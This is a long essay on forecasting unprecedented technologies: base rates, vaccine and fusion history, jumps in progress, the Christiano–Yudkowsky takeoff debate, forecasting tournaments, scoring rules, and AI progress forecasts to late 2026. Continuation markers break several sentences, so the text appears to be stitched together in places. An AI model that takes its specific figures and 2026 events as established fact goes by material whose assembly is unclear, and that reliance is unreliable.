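Before 2020, no one had developed a vaccine for a new target in less than about four years, the time it took for mumps in the 1960s. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months later. That was an emergency authorisation, but full American approval came only nineteen months after the genome was published.

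If we count 25 earlier vaccines, none of them ready within a year, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 4% chance of being ready that quickly. Describing the next one as a human coronavirus vaccine or a messenger RNA vaccine made its prospects look worse, because no regulator had ever licensed either kind.

Much of the time in the old record, however, was spent waiting for money between stages of testing, for enough volunteers to catch the disease, and for factories that nobody would build until the results were in. In 2020 governments paid for factories in advance and companies ran stages of testing in parallel. The virus was also spreading so fast that Pfizer's trial of about 44,000 people had enough infections to give an answer within months. Research on two related diseases, SARS and MERS, had already shown which viral protein to target.

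Most of this was public by the spring. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March, nine weeks after the genome appeared, and Anthony Fauci, the American government's leading infectious disease expert, was saying a vaccine would take twelve to eighteen months. His estimate was slightly too long, but much closer than four years.

Money and urgency do not always produce a new technology. In April 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but as of 2026 none has been licensed. Early in 2020 doctors could see that most people recovered from Covid-19, so the human immune system could evidently defeat the virus, whereas almost nobody's immune system clears HIV unaided.

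### Technologies that are still missing

At a conference in Geneva in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. Seventy-one years later, no fusion plant sells electricity. Fusion is possible, since it powers the Sun and hydrogen bombs. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet by hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, the large international reactor under construction in France, is not scheduled to run on deuterium-tritium fuel until 2039.

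Controlled fusion has released more energy than reached the fuel, but no one has yet produced commercial fusion power. A forecaster who does not say which event they mean could claim to have been right either way.

Flying cars have existed for decades. Moulton Taylor's Aerocar, a car with detachable wings, flew in 1949 and received US certification in 1956, but he built only a handful. In 2025 Chinese regulators cleared the company EHang to carry paying passengers in small pilotless aircraft, which cannot drive on roads. Flying cars are still marginal as everyday transport in 2026.

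Flying cars required no new discovery, but few people had a good reason to choose one over an ordinary car and an airline ticket. Newcomb was better on the question of demand than on the physics. He imagined a Bostonian who keeps a pair of wings in the vestibule, and doubted that they would get him to New York faster or more cheaply than the train.

### Why lists of mistaken sceptics mislead

Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* is one of many collections of experts' claims that something couldn't be done. Quotations in such collections need checking. Newcomb supposedly called heavier-than-air flight "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", but Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* notes that people always repeat the line without a source.

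Even an accurate list would mislead, because it would leave out the sceptics who were right. In the same 1901 article, Newcomb mentions that Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who thought this absurd, but the scientists were right. Newcomb also doubted that airships would ever carry passengers and freight under ordinary conditions, and he was roughly right.

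If sceptics dismiss a hundred proposed inventions and ten of them arrive, the sceptics were right nine times out of ten, but someone could still fill a page with their ten embarrassing quotations. The optimists' wrong predictions could fill nine pages.

To find out how often sceptics are right, we need to count all the predictions. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change, and experts were no more accurate about their own subjects than anyone else.

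That is a poor result for people who rely on a lack of precedent, but it may be a little unfair to them. People rarely predict that something will not change unless somebody has suggested that it might. The predictions of no change were therefore probably about unusually doubtful cases, and left out thousands of things that stayed the same without comment.

### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

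In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright had eight experts grade each one on a five-point scale running from a remarkable success to "What were they thinking?" (*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, 2002). About 45 of the hundred had an average grade in the top two categories and were counted as accurate.

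The best-rated forecasts included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to the home. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, a much higher share than in the other fields. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, drew a similar lesson from Kahn and Wiener's work. Projecting the pace of the mid-1960s forward would have greatly overestimated progress in transport, materials and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. Some of the technologies that had not appeared, such as fully automated grocery stores, were feasible but unwanted.

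Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, tried to work out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. For a second list of "less likely" innovations, they would have accepted odds anywhere between 1:5 and 5:1. The top of that range is a probability of 83%, so they presumably gave everything on the first list a higher probability, which would mean they were far too confident.

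A sceptic who gave every item a 5% chance because it hadn't happened yet would have been almost as badly wrong, since the right average was 45%. But the 45% applies only to innovations that well-informed people had picked as very likely, not to the much larger number of things that nobody thought worth listing. Many items also extended existing technologies, such as the laser, so they were not firsts in any strong sense.

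The judges also disagreed a good deal because many forecasts were vague, and nobody had asked other people in 1967 to forecast the same hundred items, so we can't tell how hard they were. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for better evidence and found similar flaws in almost every collection of old forecasts. One forecast from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which is too vague to judge because it's unclear whether a chess computer would count. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and often had no reason to think anyone would check their forecasts. Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts, but found its results hard to learn from too. He noted that most writers on the subject just list prescient forecasts or foolish ones, depending on what they want to prove.

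### How often progress jumps

Another way to get a denominator is to measure the technologies themselves. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected 38 historical trends in 21 areas, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each new record, it calculated how many years of progress at the old rate the record represented. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that was 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

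They called a jump large if it was worth at least a century of progress at the previous rate, and robust if it clearly departed from a well-defined trend. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the Paris Gun, which the Germans built to shell Paris from 75 miles away. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one such jump. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any year, or about 2% over twenty years.

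The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat these rates as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Pooling all the years in all the trends gives a lower rate of about 0.02% a year, because the pool includes thousands of ancient years with poor data. Although large robust jumps were rare in any given year, they accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress on average.

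The first occurrence of a technology does not always bring a jump in performance, and a jump can come years later. The Wright Flyer's top speed was an unremarkable 30 miles an hour or so, and the official speed records that followed rose fairly smoothly for half a century. But early aeroplanes could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic, and when they first did, in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. A similar jump came in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew. Grace argues that anyone watching could have predicted it, because rockets were improving faster than planes and a missile has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent.

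In both cases, before the event first happened, the measure the public cared about had barely moved, but a less visible one was rising steadily towards a threshold. A forecaster who knows of such a threshold should track how far the measure is from it instead of counting the years without success.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on abrupt change

Two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have argued over what the rarity of jumps implies for AI, most fully in a series of conversations they published in 2021. Both expected AI to transform the world, but they disagreed about whether it would do so abruptly.

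Christiano argues that when something is obviously valuable, many people work on it and try many approaches, and that most progress in such fields has been gradual by most measures. He counts AI among these fields, so he thinks anyone who expects a sudden leap needs a specific reason why AI would be an exception. He accepts that there can be such reasons, and thinks people could have given excellent ones for nuclear weapons. Gradual progress in his sense can still be fast. In a 2018 essay, he defined a slow transition as one in which the world economy doubles in four years before it first doubles in one.

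Yudkowsky thinks there is such a reason for AI. He has compared self-improving AI to Fermi's reactor, where the reaction died away while each neutron led to slightly less than one more on average, and grew by itself once the average passed one. An AI whose improvements make it better at finding further improvements might cross a similar threshold. Christiano was not persuaded that AI has such a threshold, or that a field full of competitors would fail to notice a system near it.

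Critics have also objected that Christiano's rule is too easy to defend after the fact. If a small group made a sudden breakthrough with a new technique, his defenders could say that few people had been working on *that* technique, so the field had not really been crowded. Christiano answers that new approaches usually start out worse than the old ones. Solar panels and early cars did, and investors had years to notice them improving before they overtook older technologies. This is a good answer for products that take years to build, but a weaker one for software, where the gap between an idea and a working system can be short.

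The historical data support Christiano's view of how often jumps happen. Even researchers who were looking for jumps found only about one large, robust jump per thousand years of a typical trend. The two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years' progress. But a low base rate is only a starting point. Nuclear weapons came from the same history, and a sound argument about neutrons rightly outweighed a thousand years of chemical explosives. The dispute therefore depends on whether the argument about self-improvement is equally sound, which counting past jumps in technologies such as ships and bridges cannot settle.

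Christiano's argument also does not make AGI itself unlikely, because a technology can improve smoothly every year and eventually do something that no machine has done before.

### Signs that separated the cases

The better signs that a new technology would arrive were that its hardest step had already worked in some partial form and that someone would pay for the rest. An example in nature, such as birds or the Sun, was not a reliable sign. Expert opinion was also unreliable, since Wilbur Wright and Rutherford were as expert as anyone and still made wrong predictions.

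| Technology and date of judgment | Had the hardest step partly worked? | Would anyone pay for the rest? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, 1901 | Yes, in gliders and a powered model | Yes, on a small scale | Flew in 1903 |
| Chain reaction, 1933 | No | Hardly anyone | Worked in 1942 |
| Chain reaction, spring 1939 | Yes, uranium released spare neutrons | Yes, once war came | Worked in 1942 |
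| Covid-19 vaccine, March 2020 | Yes, experimental vaccines had protected animals from MERS | Yes | Authorised in December 2020 |
| AIDS vaccine, 1984 | No | Yes | None by 2026 |
| Commercial fusion, 1955 | No, only in bombs | Yes | None by 2026 |
| Everyday flying cars, 1956 | Yes, at full size | Few buyers | Marginal in 2026 |

The technologies that arrived had both signs shortly beforehand, and the others lacked at least one. The chain reaction had neither sign in 1933, so a forecaster relying on them would not have expected it until 1939. Fusion has come much closer to having the first sign since 2022, which is a reason to give it better odds now than its seventy-one years of failure suggest.

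This is very weak evidence, because it covers only six technologies, all famous, and it is easy to pick out the right signs when the results are known. If three of the six have some irrelevant feature, there is a 1 in 20 chance that they are exactly the three that succeeded. Someone who tried twenty unrelated features of that kind would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one that matched the successes exactly.

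Even taken at face value, the table does not justify a large change in a forecast. All three successes had both signs, if we judge the chain reaction as of 1939, and none of the three failures did. Laplace's rule then gives a 4/5 probability of seeing both signs in a success and 1/5 in a failure, a likelihood ratio of four in favour of arrival. Judging the chain reaction as of 1933 lowers the ratio to three. A forecaster who started at 10% would therefore move to between 25% and 31%, and less after allowing for hindsight.

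## How forecasters who expected no change have scored

Anyone who draws lessons from famous inventions already knows how they turned out. Forecasts written down in advance avoid this problem, and enough of them now exist to check how well a no-change forecast does. A no-change forecast is a prediction that things will stay as they are. For an event that has never happened, this means predicting that it still won't have happened by the deadline.

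### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, 169 people made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* graded their predictions on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

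The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

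Tetlock had found something similar decades earlier. He collected 82,000 predictions from 284 political experts, who did worse than simple models that extended recent trends, as Zucker recounts in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*.

The tournament's participants made large errors in both directions. In July 2025, an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for the first time. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three AI benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), superforecasters gave what happened an average chance of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%.

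Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert said $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their median forecasts for carbon dioxide captured from the air by machines were 320,000 and 600,000 tonnes a year, respectively. The actual figure was 10,000, so a forecast of zero would have been much closer.

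These forecasters expected too little change in one field and too much in another, and a rule that ignores all the details can beat forecasters who make both mistakes.

The questions also somewhat favored the no-change rule. Many were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly, and the deadlines were short. An event with a 3% chance of happening each year has a 91% chance of not happening within three years, but only a 40% chance of not happening within thirty. A good three-year record for predicting "it won't happen" is therefore poor evidence about the next thirty years. Accuracy on the 38 questions also had almost no correlation with what participants believed about risks later in the century.

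### How often the answer is "No"

People who say that nothing ever happens sometimes point out that most questions on prediction markets resolve "No". On these markets, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, counted the outcomes on two large exchanges through 2025. Of the approximately 210,000 questions on Kalshi, 62% of those with an answer resolved No. On Polymarket the figure was 60% across sports, cryptocurrency and politics, and 69% for politics alone.

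Much of this comes from how exchanges write questions. Polymarket split the 2024 presidential election into separate questions about Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and other candidates. With ten candidates, nine of the questions resolve No even though somebody is bound to win. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) reports that Polymarket's political events contained 4.1 questions each on average. If every event had exactly one right answer, 76% of the questions would resolve No, however turbulent politics was. Wording also matters. If the prime minister stays in office, "Will the prime minister resign this year?" resolves No, but "Will the prime minister last the year?" resolves Yes.

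Prices may already reflect the high rate of No, so that rate also doesn't show that traders expect too much to happen. A better test is whether unlikely outcomes happen less often than their prices imply. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data on 588 million Polymarket trades, purchases priced below ten cents lost 6.3% on average when every question had equal weight, but *gained* 4.1% when the researchers grouped related questions and gave every group equal weight. The answer therefore depends on how one groups the questions, even with this much data.

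Kalshi's political markets provide better support for the sceptic. Le estimates that a week before the deadline, contracts trading at 70 cents had about an 83% chance of paying out, and those trading at 30 cents had about a 17% chance. Political traders therefore overrated the less likely outcome, though that outcome isn't always the one that involves change.

The share of questions that resolve No can also change quickly. Dubrawski quotes Anthony Aguirre of Metaculus, who noticed in July 2020 that "things are happening". Historically, about 30% of the site's yes-or-no questions had resolved Yes, but the share was 54% for those resolving since the start of March. A forecaster who kept answering No because of the old rate would have been wrong more often than right during those months.

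The overall share of questions that resolved No is therefore a base rate for questions that somebody thought worth posting, including ones about football results and tomorrow's temperature. None of these counts separates out events that would have been the first of their kind, so we can't tell from them how often a lack of precedent misleads forecasters.

### The rock that says nothing will happen

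Scott Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes people whose job is to spot rare events. A security guard at a pillow shop hears noises at night, but whenever he checks, it is the wind, so he eventually stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock that has "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it. A rock could also replace a futurist who dismisses every new technology, though in Alexander's telling that futurist gets the best score of anyone.

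Alexander's main worry is false confidence. Suppose a simple rule of thumb makes you 99.9% sure that something won't happen. You then consult several experts, who all agree, and you become 99.999% sure. You have treated their agreement as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100. But if they were privately relying on the same rule of thumb, they have told you nothing new, and you should have stayed at 99.9%.

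Another of his stories shows how such experts come to be in charge. A volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, and a queen appoints scholars to watch it. Honest ones sometimes raise the alarm, and she punishes them when nothing happens. Those who always say it won't erupt get promoted. After five hundred years, only they are left, and then it erupts. At those odds, five hundred quiet years in a row are more likely than not, with a probability of 61%.

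How well forecasters who expect no change appear to do depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over the questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, as used here, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, also averaged. Lower is better for both.

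Suppose there are 100 possible events and five of them happen.

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every event | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| 1% for every event | 0.0491 | 0.240 |
| 0.1% for every event | 0.0499 | 0.346 |
| 0% for every event | 0.0500 | infinite |
| 40% for ten events (four happen), 1% for the other ninety (one happens) | 0.0339 | 0.122 |

If the true risk is 5%, a forecaster who always says 1% understates it fivefold, yet has a Brier score only 3% worse than someone who always says 5%. The logarithmic score is 21% worse. The Brier penalty for a single forecast can't exceed 1, so forecasting 0% scores almost the same as forecasting 1%, whereas the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

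Luck can easily hide a 3% gap. If there are only twenty events, each with a true chance of 5%, there is a 36% chance that none happens. The forecaster who said 1% then scores better under both rules, and an employer who promotes the top scorer will promote the wrong person.

The forecaster in the last row picks out ten events that deserve more attention than the rest. Six of those ten don't happen, but both scores still improve by far more than they do in going from 1% to 5%. Skill in forecasting rare events consists mostly of telling the more likely ones from the less likely, which a rule that gives the same answer every time, like the rock, cannot do.

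Neither score reflects what is at stake. Suppose each of the 100 events would cost a company $1 million, and protecting against each one would cost $30,000. The protection is worth buying if the chance of each event is 5%, but not if it is 1%. A company that believes the 1% forecaster saves $3 million on protection but loses $5 million from the events that happen, even though that forecast scored almost as well as the best one available.

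The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Alexander in *Rock is Strong*, on his blog TheZvi. He doesn't believe the futurist would have the best score. If people keep score properly, he argues, one surprising event will ruin the score of a forecaster who gives every change a probability near zero. The table suggests that Mowshowitz is right under the logarithmic score, and that Alexander is right under the Brier score, where the futurist may lead for years and then end up only slightly behind.

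Mowshowitz also doubts that many of these rules are right 99.9% of the time. "Perpetual motion machines don't work" is that reliable, but "strange-sounding medical claims are wrong" is less so, and he doubts that it reaches even 98% for treatments proposed during the Covid-19 pandemic. It is also unclear what "nothing ever changes" predicts. Plenty of countries have become dictatorships, so a forecaster applying the rule to Hungary has to decide whether a slide into dictatorship there would count as a change or as more of the same. That decision means choosing a reference class, which takes judgment that the rule doesn't provide.

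He is less worried than Alexander about false confidence. Everyone knows these rules of thumb, he argues, so a listener should assume that the experts use them too and not count the same evidence twice. He adds that experts who merely repeat a rule are still useful because they confirm that it applies to the case. That seems right when the rule is 90% reliable and the listener isn't sure which class the case belongs to. It is much less reassuring when the rule is 99.9% reliable and the listener needs to know whether this case is the exception.

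His best point is that the queen said she wanted to know about eruptions but rewarded people for keeping her calm. He suggests that she should grow suspicious if too many years pass without a false alarm, and should sometimes plant fake warning signs to see who reports them. Real people face the same pressure. Zucker describes how Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, told her family in early February 2020 to prepare for quarantine, but was more cautious in print because she didn't want to sound alarmist or get ahead of health officials.

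Mowshowitz thinks ignoring warnings can also be sensible. If a hurricane warning means only a 2% chance of a hurricane, and cancelling voyages is expensive, the ships should sail. But that decision requires weighing the 2% risk against the cost of staying in port, which nobody can do if the forecaster has rounded the risk down to zero.

### AI forecasts scored up to late 2026

AI is a hard test for the no-change forecast because so much about it has been changing. In December 2024 the newsletter AI Digest began asking people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, later helped review the answers of 421 forecasters. The first column of figures below also shows what a no-change forecaster would have predicted.

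| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
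| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts were nearly perfect on two benchmarks and reasonably close on two more. A no-change forecast would have done worse on all five benchmarks, even after allowing for a new OpenAI model that raised the starting scores for software and mathematics soon after the survey opened. It would also have done worse on revenue, which the forecasters underestimated by almost half. It would have done better only on public concern, which barely changed.

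These 421 people were not typical, since half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines later did just as well on the survey, which suggests that the group's results were not simply due to enthusiasm that happened to suit an unusually fast year. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue.

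More cautious forecasters did badly. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Only the most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by 2030. AI was already at 53% by the end of 2025.

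That last figure comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a writer on the panel, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it scored 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

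Todd's explanation of his mistakes is useful to anyone who relies on past rates. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He had also misread the early part of the curves. When a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the next gain may be another doubling rather than another two points.

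The many failures on his list are not independent. Nearly all the questions depended on how fast AI models were improving, so a person who got that wrong would get most of them wrong together. The list is evidence of one large mistake, and gives a poor idea of how often forecasters make mistakes of that kind. An older analysis for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications.

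Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Forecasts of no change have so far done well for the economy as a whole and badly for AI abilities and AI companies' revenues. They also did well in the 2022 tournament on quantities that moved slowly.

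People who expected extremely fast change were wrong in the other direction, though by less than a no-change forecaster would have been. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than humans during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They revised this to about 75% in July 2026. For example, they had predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but it had reached only 74.5%. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. A no-change forecast corresponds to a pace of zero on this scale, which is further from the measured pace than a scenario many people considered wild.

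### 167 years and the Riemann hypothesis

The largest recent failure of the argument from precedent was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one, and no AI had solved any. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of that importance. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

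Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains his forecast on a similar question, about the Millennium Prize Problems, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He rejected a base rate of one solution in the twenty-five years since the prizes began, because the problems had been open for roughly a century on average. People had solved one of the seven, which gives one solution in about 700 problem-years, or a little under 1% a year for the remaining six combined. But he gave a 40% chance by 2030, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. The panel's medians were 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters.

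In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year at 5%, as Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. That was far above the figure of about 0.4% that Mayland's rough record implies for the remaining half of the year, but it was still too low. In September OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases.

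On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found with Claude, the company's AI model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

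A forecaster using Sevilla and Erdil's formula, *t*/(*T*+*t*), would have given the hypothesis about a 0.6% chance of being proved in 2026. That rate was accurate over the whole period, since someone who had said 0.6% every year from 1859 would have expected one proof in 167 years, and there was one. But it didn't help identify the year. The formula gave a proof in 1926 more than twice the probability of one in 2026, because the hypothesis had gone unproved for less time by then.

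Those 167 years offered almost no evidence about what happened in 2026, because they were years of human attempts, and AI systems that could seriously attempt such a problem had existed for perhaps a year or two. AI scores on FrontierMath had risen from 2% to 94% in under two years. Todd saw the scores rising but expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with truly new ideas. This was reasonable, and many mathematicians would have agreed, but it was a theory about AI rather than something the record showed.

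Events that forecasters rate at 5% should happen one time in twenty, so this one does not prove that the forecast was bad. It does favour a forecast of 50% over one of 5% by a likelihood ratio of ten. It also came after years of errors in the same direction, which is why Alexander calls AI an anomaly for methods that work well on most other subjects.

Some of these forecasts may still score well. LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication, so a proof from 2026 can't count before late 2028. Mayland noticed the waiting period and gave 2027 a 2% chance. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently", which may exclude the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because Alpöge guided the early part of the work. A forecaster who answered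 No to both questions about 2027 could therefore score almost perfectly without having predicted that proof.

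## Combining the record with specific evidence

Once a forecaster has chosen a class of past cases and estimated a probability from its record, specific evidence can raise or lower that probability. Evidence that the event is close, such as a working prototype, multiplies the odds. Evidence that the record may no longer apply is easier to handle by averaging two forecasts, one assuming conditions are the same and one assuming they have changed.

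### Multiplying the odds

Suppose the record gives a machine that nobody has ever built a 2% chance of arriving in the next ten years. Then a team gets a small version to run. Bayes' rule combines the two like this:

1. Turn the starting probability into odds. A probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.
2. Estimate how likely it is that such a prototype would exist by now if the machine were going to arrive within ten years, and how likely if it weren't. Say 60% and 3%.
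3. Divide 60% by 3% to get the likelihood ratio, which is 20.
4. Multiply the odds by 20, which makes them 20 to 49.
5. Turn the odds back into a probability: 20/(20 + 49) = 29%.

A sign that is 20 times as common when an event is coming as when it isn't can still leave the event less likely than not. Out of 1,000 such machines, 20 arrive within ten years, and 12 of those have a prototype by now. Of the 980 that don't arrive in that time, about 29 also have one. So only 12 of the roughly 41 machines with prototypes arrive within ten years.

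The 3% is the estimate people most often skip. If prototypes existed for 30% of the machines that don't arrive, instead of 3%, the likelihood ratio would be 2 and the forecast only 4%. To estimate this figure, a forecaster has to look for cases in which the sign appeared and nothing followed, which are much harder to find than famous successes. The ratio is usually a rough guess, so it helps to try several values. Here, a ratio of 5 gives 9%, and a ratio of 50 gives 51%.

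The absence of a sign is also evidence. If no prototype exists, the likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 97%, or 0.41, and the forecast falls from 2% to 0.8%. Anyone who would have raised the forecast on seeing a prototype has to lower it, at least a little, when there isn't one.

A forecaster with several signs can multiply the odds by each sign's ratio only if the signs are independent. Suppose investors also start pouring money into the machine, and this too happens for 60% of the machines that arrive and 3% of those that don't. Multiplying the odds by 20 twice gives a probability of 89%. But the investors were probably reacting to the prototype. If, among machines with a prototype, 90% of those that arrive and 45% of those that don't attract investment, the investment multiplies the odds by only 2, and the probability is 45%. Ten newspaper articles about the same prototype would not raise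 it further.

It is also easy to count evidence twice, by updating on something the starting probability already includes. A forecaster who chose "machines with a working prototype" as the reference class cannot then multiply by 20 for the prototype. Similarly, someone who measured the record in research effort instead of years has already allowed for growing effort, and shouldn't add another factor because funding has risen sharply.

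### Mixing two models

Some evidence helps show whether the old record still applies. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that conditions have changed. If they have, the event has a 10% chance of happening each year, and if they haven't, 0.2%. The forecast for next year is then the average of the two, 5.1%.

Each year without the event then shifts some weight back to "unchanged". Five such years have a probability of 0.99 under the lower rate and 0.59 under the higher one, so the weight on "changed" falls to 0.59/(0.59 + 0.99), or 37%.

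| Quiet years since the forecast | Weight on "conditions changed" | Forecast for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 37% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 4% | 0.6% |

Nearly all of the 5.1% comes from the "changed" model, which the forecaster is unsure about. Cutting the "unchanged" rate tenfold, to 0.02%, lowers the forecast only to 5.0%, while cutting the weight on "changed" from 50% to 25% lowers it to 2.7%. Two people who disagree about such an event will therefore get little from refining the historical rate, and more from discussing how likely it is that conditions have changed and what the rate would be if they have.

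The mixture gives 34% for the whole decade. Treating 5.1% as a fixed yearly chance would give 41%, which is too high because the forecast falls with each year the event doesn't happen. The "unchanged" model alone gives 2% for the decade, the same starting point as in the prototype example. To match that example's 29%, the forecaster would need to put 43% on "changed". Both methods apply the same rule of probability, so the forecaster can use one to check the other. Tom Davidson's AGI forecast also uses a mixture, combining several rules for updating on past failure.

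The obvious way to abuse this method is to invent an alarming model, give it half the weight because nobody can refute it, and report the average. The weight needs supporting evidence, just as a likelihood ratio does. For example, if twenty earlier claims that conditions had changed were all false, Laplace's rule would give the next one a weight of only 1 in 22. The forecast would then be about 0.6% a year, still three times the historical rate.

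### When the argument itself may be wrong

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, critics feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at an Oxford conference. A physical theory can produce a number that small, but the chance that the people applying the theory have made a mistake is enormously larger.

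Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk *if the argument behind it is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

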